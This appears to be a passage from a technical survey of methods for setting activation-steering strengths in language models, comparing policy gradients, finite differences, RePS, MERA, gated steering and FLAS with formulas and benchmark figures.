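The policy gradient is noisier for long answers because each token adds a term to ψ. The variances of these terms sum to the Fisher information I(α), which measures how quickly the distribution of answers changes with α. If the score and ψ are only weakly related, the slope estimate from one answer has a standard deviation of about σ√I, where σ is the standard deviation of the score.

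Suppose each of 128 tokens contributes a variance of 0.1, so I = 12.8, and scores have a standard deviation of 0.43. The policy-gradient estimate then has a standard deviation of 1.5 from one answer and 1.1 from the average of two. The Kiefer–Wolfowitz estimate also used two answers, half a unit on either side of the current strength, and had a standard deviation of 0.61. The policy gradient would need about three times as many answers to be as precise.

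In general, the policy gradient is more precise than finite differences with half-width c if

$$c < \frac{1}{\sqrt{I(\alpha)}}$$

which is 0.28 here. If steering changed fewer tokens and each contributed only 0.01 on average, the limit would be 0.88, and the policy gradient would win at a half-width of 0.5. An experimenter can estimate I by averaging ψ² over a few dozen answers. The policy gradient also has no bias from curvature, whereas wide finite differences do.

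For a broad hump and one strength, finite differences are often the better choice. With many strengths, the policy gradient can be better, because it gets a slope for every strength from the same answers and the same backward pass. SPSA also estimates all the slopes at once, but it has to move all m strengths together. If the total shift can't be longer than L without producing gibberish, each strength can move by only L/√m, and the policy gradient becomes more precise once m exceeds about L²I. With L = 1 and the numbers above, that happens at 13 strengths. Tcheng and Zhu's robot experiments are consistent with this, since CMA-ES did better with few adjustable numbers and the gradient method GRPO did better with many.

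Neither method helps in the flat regions, so a gradient search still needs a starting point where some answers succeed.

### Policy gradients in use

No published study appears to tune a single steering strength in this way. Researchers instead use policy gradients to learn whole vectors, whose length sets the strength. Entesari and colleagues add a separate vector at every token position, just before the matrix that produces the logits. The gradient there has a simple formula, so they don't have to differentiate through the transformer's layers. They also penalise changes to the model's output probabilities, to keep the search from drifting into gibberish that the evaluator scores highly.

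They tested the method on human preferences and programming tasks, using four models with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters. It had the highest average "best-so-far reward" in six of seven combinations of model and task. This is the reward of the best answer found during optimisation, so it measures how well the method finds one good answer to one prompt, not how good a typical answer is under the final vectors. The experimenter still has to set the penalty weight, step size, number of answers per step and number of steps.

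Image generation provides some evidence as well. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) trained only steering vectors, starting from zero, on a frozen image model. The vectors raised the reward more than reinforcement learning had in two other versions of the model, but people in a user study rated the images about equally.

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, use the gradient to find a direction v and then a formula to set its strength. They limit the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered output probabilities to a budget ε. For small strengths the divergence is roughly ½α²vᵀFv, where F is the Fisher information matrix of the activations, so

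$$\alpha=\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{v^\top F v}}$$

In the bakery example, vᵀFv is the variance of M at α = 0, which is 0.39. A budget of 0.1 gives α = 0.72 and raises the probability of a lighthouse token from 5% to 15%. The true divergence at this α is 0.13 rather than 0.1, because the approximation holds only for weak steering.

Poupart and colleagues tested the formula on small game-playing networks, not language models. In a grid world with two routes, the unsteered policy took the upper one 43% of the time. With a budget of ε = 0.1, the formula raised this to 80% at a measured divergence of 0.097. Searching for the strength on validation data gave 82%, only two percentage points more. Someone still has to choose ε, which limits how much the output may change but doesn't show how much change is needed.

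### Replacing the judge with something differentiable

Another option is to maximise a differentiable quantity instead of the judged score. An early example is *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (Stoehr, Du et al., 2024), which multiplies activations at many places in the model by 1 + βα. Each place has its own learned α, and β turns the whole intervention on or off, or reverses it.

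Their tasks have two candidate answers of one token each. One prompt, for instance, states that the capital of Germany is Paris and then asks for the capital, so the candidates are "Berlin" and "Paris". Gradient descent adjusts all the multipliers to satisfy three aims:

- The correct token's logit should exceed the wrong one's by a margin when β = 1, and the reverse should hold when β = −1.
- The model's output probabilities should otherwise change as little as possible, as measured by KL divergence.
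- Most multipliers should stay at zero, which a penalty on their absolute values encourages.

On GPT-2 XL with a 19-token prompt, this method used 912 multipliers, while using a separate steering vector at each place took about 1.46 million numbers. The two approaches were about equally good at flipping the answer without disturbing other tokens. The margin and the weights of the last two aims still required a grid search over four values each, or 64 combinations.

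A difference between two logits is a good objective when the answer is one of two tokens. A lighthouse vector has no single right token, so the usual substitute is the probability of example texts. Maximising this probability can give a different strength from the one the judge would score highest. Suppose the examples for the bakery prompt continue with "beacon" 25% of the time, "harbour" 25%, "shop" 35% and "bread" 15%. With M values of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the average M in the examples is 0.6. Their likelihood is highest where the model's average M̄(α) is also 0.6. Since M̄ is 0.09 at α = 1 and 0.97 at α = 2, this happens at α ≈ 1.6. The model then produces a lighthouse token 45% of the time, close to the share in the examples, even if the judge would give more points for a higher share.

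A loss computed on example texts also misses the failure that matters most under strong steering. In use, the model continues its own output, so one odd token can lead to more until the answer collapses. The loss doesn't include this process because it is computed by having the model predict each token after well-written text.

### Preference training

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, use a loss that is closer to a judgement. Their method, RePS, takes pairs of answers to the same instruction, one that includes the concept (yᶜ) and an ordinary one (y). It trains the steering vector to make the first more likely than the second by increasing

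$$\Delta=\frac{\beta}{|y^c|}\log p_\alpha(y^c\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y|}\log p_\alpha(y\mid x)$$

Dividing by the token counts, |yᶜ| and |y|, keeps answer length from dominating. The weight β is at least 1 and is larger when the unsteered model assigns a low probability to the answer with the concept. A second term trains the model to give the ordinary answer a higher probability than the answer with the concept when the program removes the vector's direction from the activations. During training on the Gemma 2 models, α varies at random between 2 and 20 so that the vector works at a range of strengths.

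The same kind of vector, trained on the same concepts with three different losses, received very different scores from the AxBench judge:

| Training loss | Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| BiPO, an earlier preference loss | 0.199 | 0.217 |
| Likelihood of example texts | 0.663 | 0.788 |
| RePS | **0.756** | **0.892** |
| Prompting, for comparison | 0.698 | 1.075 |

BiPO rewards improvements relative to the unsteered model, which keeps the steered model close to it. Wu, Yu and colleagues suggest that this prevents drastic steering, such as mentioning a bridge in an answer about programming. But BiPO also used a fixed strength in training, so the loss may not explain the whole gap. RePS did worse than the likelihood loss with another type of intervention on Gemma 3 12B, scoring 0.651 against 0.714.

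The judge is itself a stand-in for human readers. Wu, Yu and colleagues got high scores from models trained without an end-of-text marker, and suspect that the judge gives longer answers higher scores. Optimising the judged score directly would exploit such a bias too.

RePS also still requires a search over strengths. Wu, Yu and colleagues followed the AxBench procedure and chose one of 14 strengths for each concept, ranging from 2 to 50 for Gemma 2 and from 20 to 400 for Gemma 3. Before that, they searched over learning rates, layers and other training settings, using 72 training runs for each combination of method and loss on the smaller models and 168 on the larger ones.

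### Deriving the strength from a probe

A probe is a simple model that predicts some property from an activation. If a probe can estimate how far an activation is from where it should be, a formula can give the strength needed to move it there. *To Steer or Not to Steer?* (Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to reduce mistakes on classification and multiple-choice questions, with a method called MERA (mechanistic error reduction with abstention).

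They define the model's error as 1 minus the probability it gives to the correct label, and train a linear probe w · h at each layer to predict it. They then look for the smallest change u that brings the predicted error down to a threshold τ:

$$\min_u \lVert u\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot(h+u)\le\tau$$

If the predicted error is already at or below τ, the best change is none. Otherwise, only the part of u along w affects the prediction, and any other part just makes u longer. So u = αw, and setting w · h + α‖w‖² equal to τ gives

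$$\alpha=\min\!\left(0,\;\frac{\tau-w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\right)$$

(The paper prints max instead of min in this line, which contradicts its solution one step earlier.) For example, take w = (0.1, 0.2) and τ = 0.5. An activation of (2, 3) has a predicted error of 0.8, so α = −0.3 / 0.05 = −6, and the activation moves to (1.4, 1.8), where the predicted error is 0.5. An activation of (1, 1) has a predicted error of 0.3 and does not move. The intervention therefore caps the activation's component along w.

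The formula guarantees a lower prediction from the probe, not a better answer. A probe may pick up a direction that accompanies errors without causing them, and steering along it would then change nothing useful. Hedström and colleagues therefore test ten thresholds on separate questions with known answers. They accept a threshold only if it raises accuracy by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\delta)}{2N}}$$

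where K is the number of thresholds, N the number of questions and δ the accepted risk of error. With K = 10, δ = 0.01 and 250 questions, accuracy must rise by 12 percentage points. With 1,000 questions, 6 points are enough. If no threshold qualifies, they don't steer at all.

This margin is the standard one for scores between 0 and 1, but the change in accuracy on a single question can be −1, 0 or 1. That range needs a margin twice as wide, so the claimed 99% guarantee looks too strong.

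The results cover 60 combinations of six models, five datasets and two ways of reading off the answer. MERA raised accuracy in 24 of them, sometimes by a lot: on one spam-detection task it eliminated 87% of a model's errors. It made no difference in 34, in many cases presumably because no threshold qualified, and did very slightly worse than no steering in two. Steering with the weights of a logistic probe, without MERA's calibration, reduced accuracy to zero in six combinations.

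Abstaining can also miss improvements. On sentiment classification with the instruction-tuned Llama model, MERA had no effect, while a plain difference of means halved the errors. MERA also gained almost nothing on the MMLU questions. The threshold must still be searched for, and the experimenter must choose δ and how to regularise the probes. The search takes little compute because these tasks have known answers and need no judge.

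*RAPTOR* (2026) uses the same kind of formula to steer towards a concept. At each layer, it computes the smallest strength at which a logistic probe detects the concept with a chosen confidence, and it can skip layers where the probe is inaccurate. The user therefore sets a target confidence and an accuracy threshold instead of α.

### Strengths that vary within an answer

MERA ties the strength to one kind of intervention. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, instead multiply the strength of any steering method by a gate. For an added vector,

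$$h' = h+\alpha\,g(h)\,v$$

where g(h) is a number between 0 and 1 from a logistic classifier. For toxicity, they train the classifier at each layer to distinguish 32 toxic sentences from 32 neutral ones. At α = 2, a token with a gate of 0.95 gets a strength of 1.9 and one with a gate of 0.05 gets 0.1.

They compared methods at the strength that reduced toxicity most while raising perplexity by at most 5% and lowering MMLU accuracy by at most 3%. The table shows the percentage of toxic output:

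| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| Difference of means | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Difference of means with gate | **8.6** | **3.5** | **9.8** |

They appear to have chosen these strengths on the same data they report results on, so all the results may look slightly too good. But the gate also helped across the whole range of strengths, which is stronger evidence than one row of settings.

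Gradients can train the gate together with the intervention. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues do this with a loss that moves activations on toxic text towards those on harmless text, plus a penalty for changing activations on neutral text. Without the penalty, the gate stays close to 1 everywhere, which makes it useless. Compared with training the gate separately for the same method, joint training lowered toxicity on Gemma from 2.3% to 0.9%, using the better of two gate functions, but raised it on the smaller Qwen model from 4.0% to 5.2%.

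The overall strength α still needs a search, and they swept it from 0 to 10. They also chose the neutral sentences, the number of dimensions the classifier sees, and a minimum classifier accuracy, which was 0 for toxicity but 0.75 for another concept.

Gates seem most useful when many tokens need no steering. Wu, Yu and colleagues tried two kinds of learned gate on AxBench concepts, and several schedules that changed the steering strength during an answer, but the gains were negligible. A lighthouse vector should affect every answer, so it needs a gate less than a toxicity vector, which should leave most text unchanged.

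Other rules for varying the strength also leave parameters to be set. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes a rule that steers more when a trial intervention changes the next-token probabilities more. This rule needs a maximum strength. Another rule steers more when a probe's score is low, and needs two global constants. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) studies which tokens to steer and holds α fixed.

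### One fixed strength for every concept

FLAS comes closest to eliminating the search for each concept. Its network takes the activation h, a description of the concept c and a time t, and outputs a direction of movement v_θ. Starting at t = 0, the program repeats this update N times:

$$h\leftarrow h+\frac{T}{N}\,v_\theta(h,t,c),\qquad t\leftarrow t+\frac{T}{N}$$

The total time T acts as the strength. If v_θ were constant, this would be ordinary steering with α = T. Because the network takes the current activation as input at every step, it can move some tokens further than others. Jin and colleagues train it to predict example texts for about 16,000 concepts, with T drawn at random between 0.5 and 2, so it learns to produce good text across that range.

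On Gemma 2 2B, with T = 2 for every concept, FLAS scored 1.015 on concepts outside its training set, and prompting scored 0.762. On Gemma 2 9B, FLAS scored 1.113 and prompting scored 1.091, a difference too small to mean much given the noise between concepts.

The baseline scores come from earlier papers with their own protocols. The FLAS evaluation allowed answers of up to 256 tokens, whereas AxBench allowed only 128, and Wu, Yu and colleagues found that prompting usually scores higher when answers can be longer. Some of the 0.25 gap on the smaller model may therefore come from answer length. Most of the steering methods in the comparison had the advantage of a strength tuned for each concept, but FLAS still scored far higher than they did.

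Jin and colleagues still had to choose T, the layer, the number of steps and the weight of a penalty that keeps different concepts from sharing one direction. Steering at layer 15 instead of 20 lowered the score to 0.946, and removing the penalty lowered it to 0.932. They don't report how much tuning T for each concept would raise the score.

FLAS also needs training for every base model, and it overtook prompting only when trained on somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts. It makes generation on the 2-billion-parameter model 52% slower. After about 270 answers, the added time exceeds what an ordinary search would spend generating its 140 answers. Saving a search therefore doesn't justify using FLAS for a single concept, and it is worth using there only if its answers are better.

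### How much search remains

| Method | Set by a gradient or formula | Still chosen by search or by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient on α | Direction and size of each move | Starting strength, step size, answers per step |
| Poupart and colleagues | Vector, and its strength for a given budget | KL budget |
| Activation Scaling | All multipliers | Margin and two weights |
| RePS | Vector | Strength for each concept, training settings |
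| MERA | Strength for each token | Error threshold for each task, accepted risk |
| Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering | Share of the strength each token gets | Overall strength, neutral examples, classifier settings |
| FLAS | Movement of each token | One value of T, layer, steps, penalty weight |

A setting that still has to be tuned takes far fewer answers to tune if one value works for many concepts, because every concept's answers then help to choose it. Comparing 14 values of T on 500 concepts, with one answer per concept at each value, would take 7,000 answers, a tenth of what AxBench needed to tune 500 strengths separately. If the scores were as noisy as FLAS's, the average score for each value would have a standard error of about 0.02.
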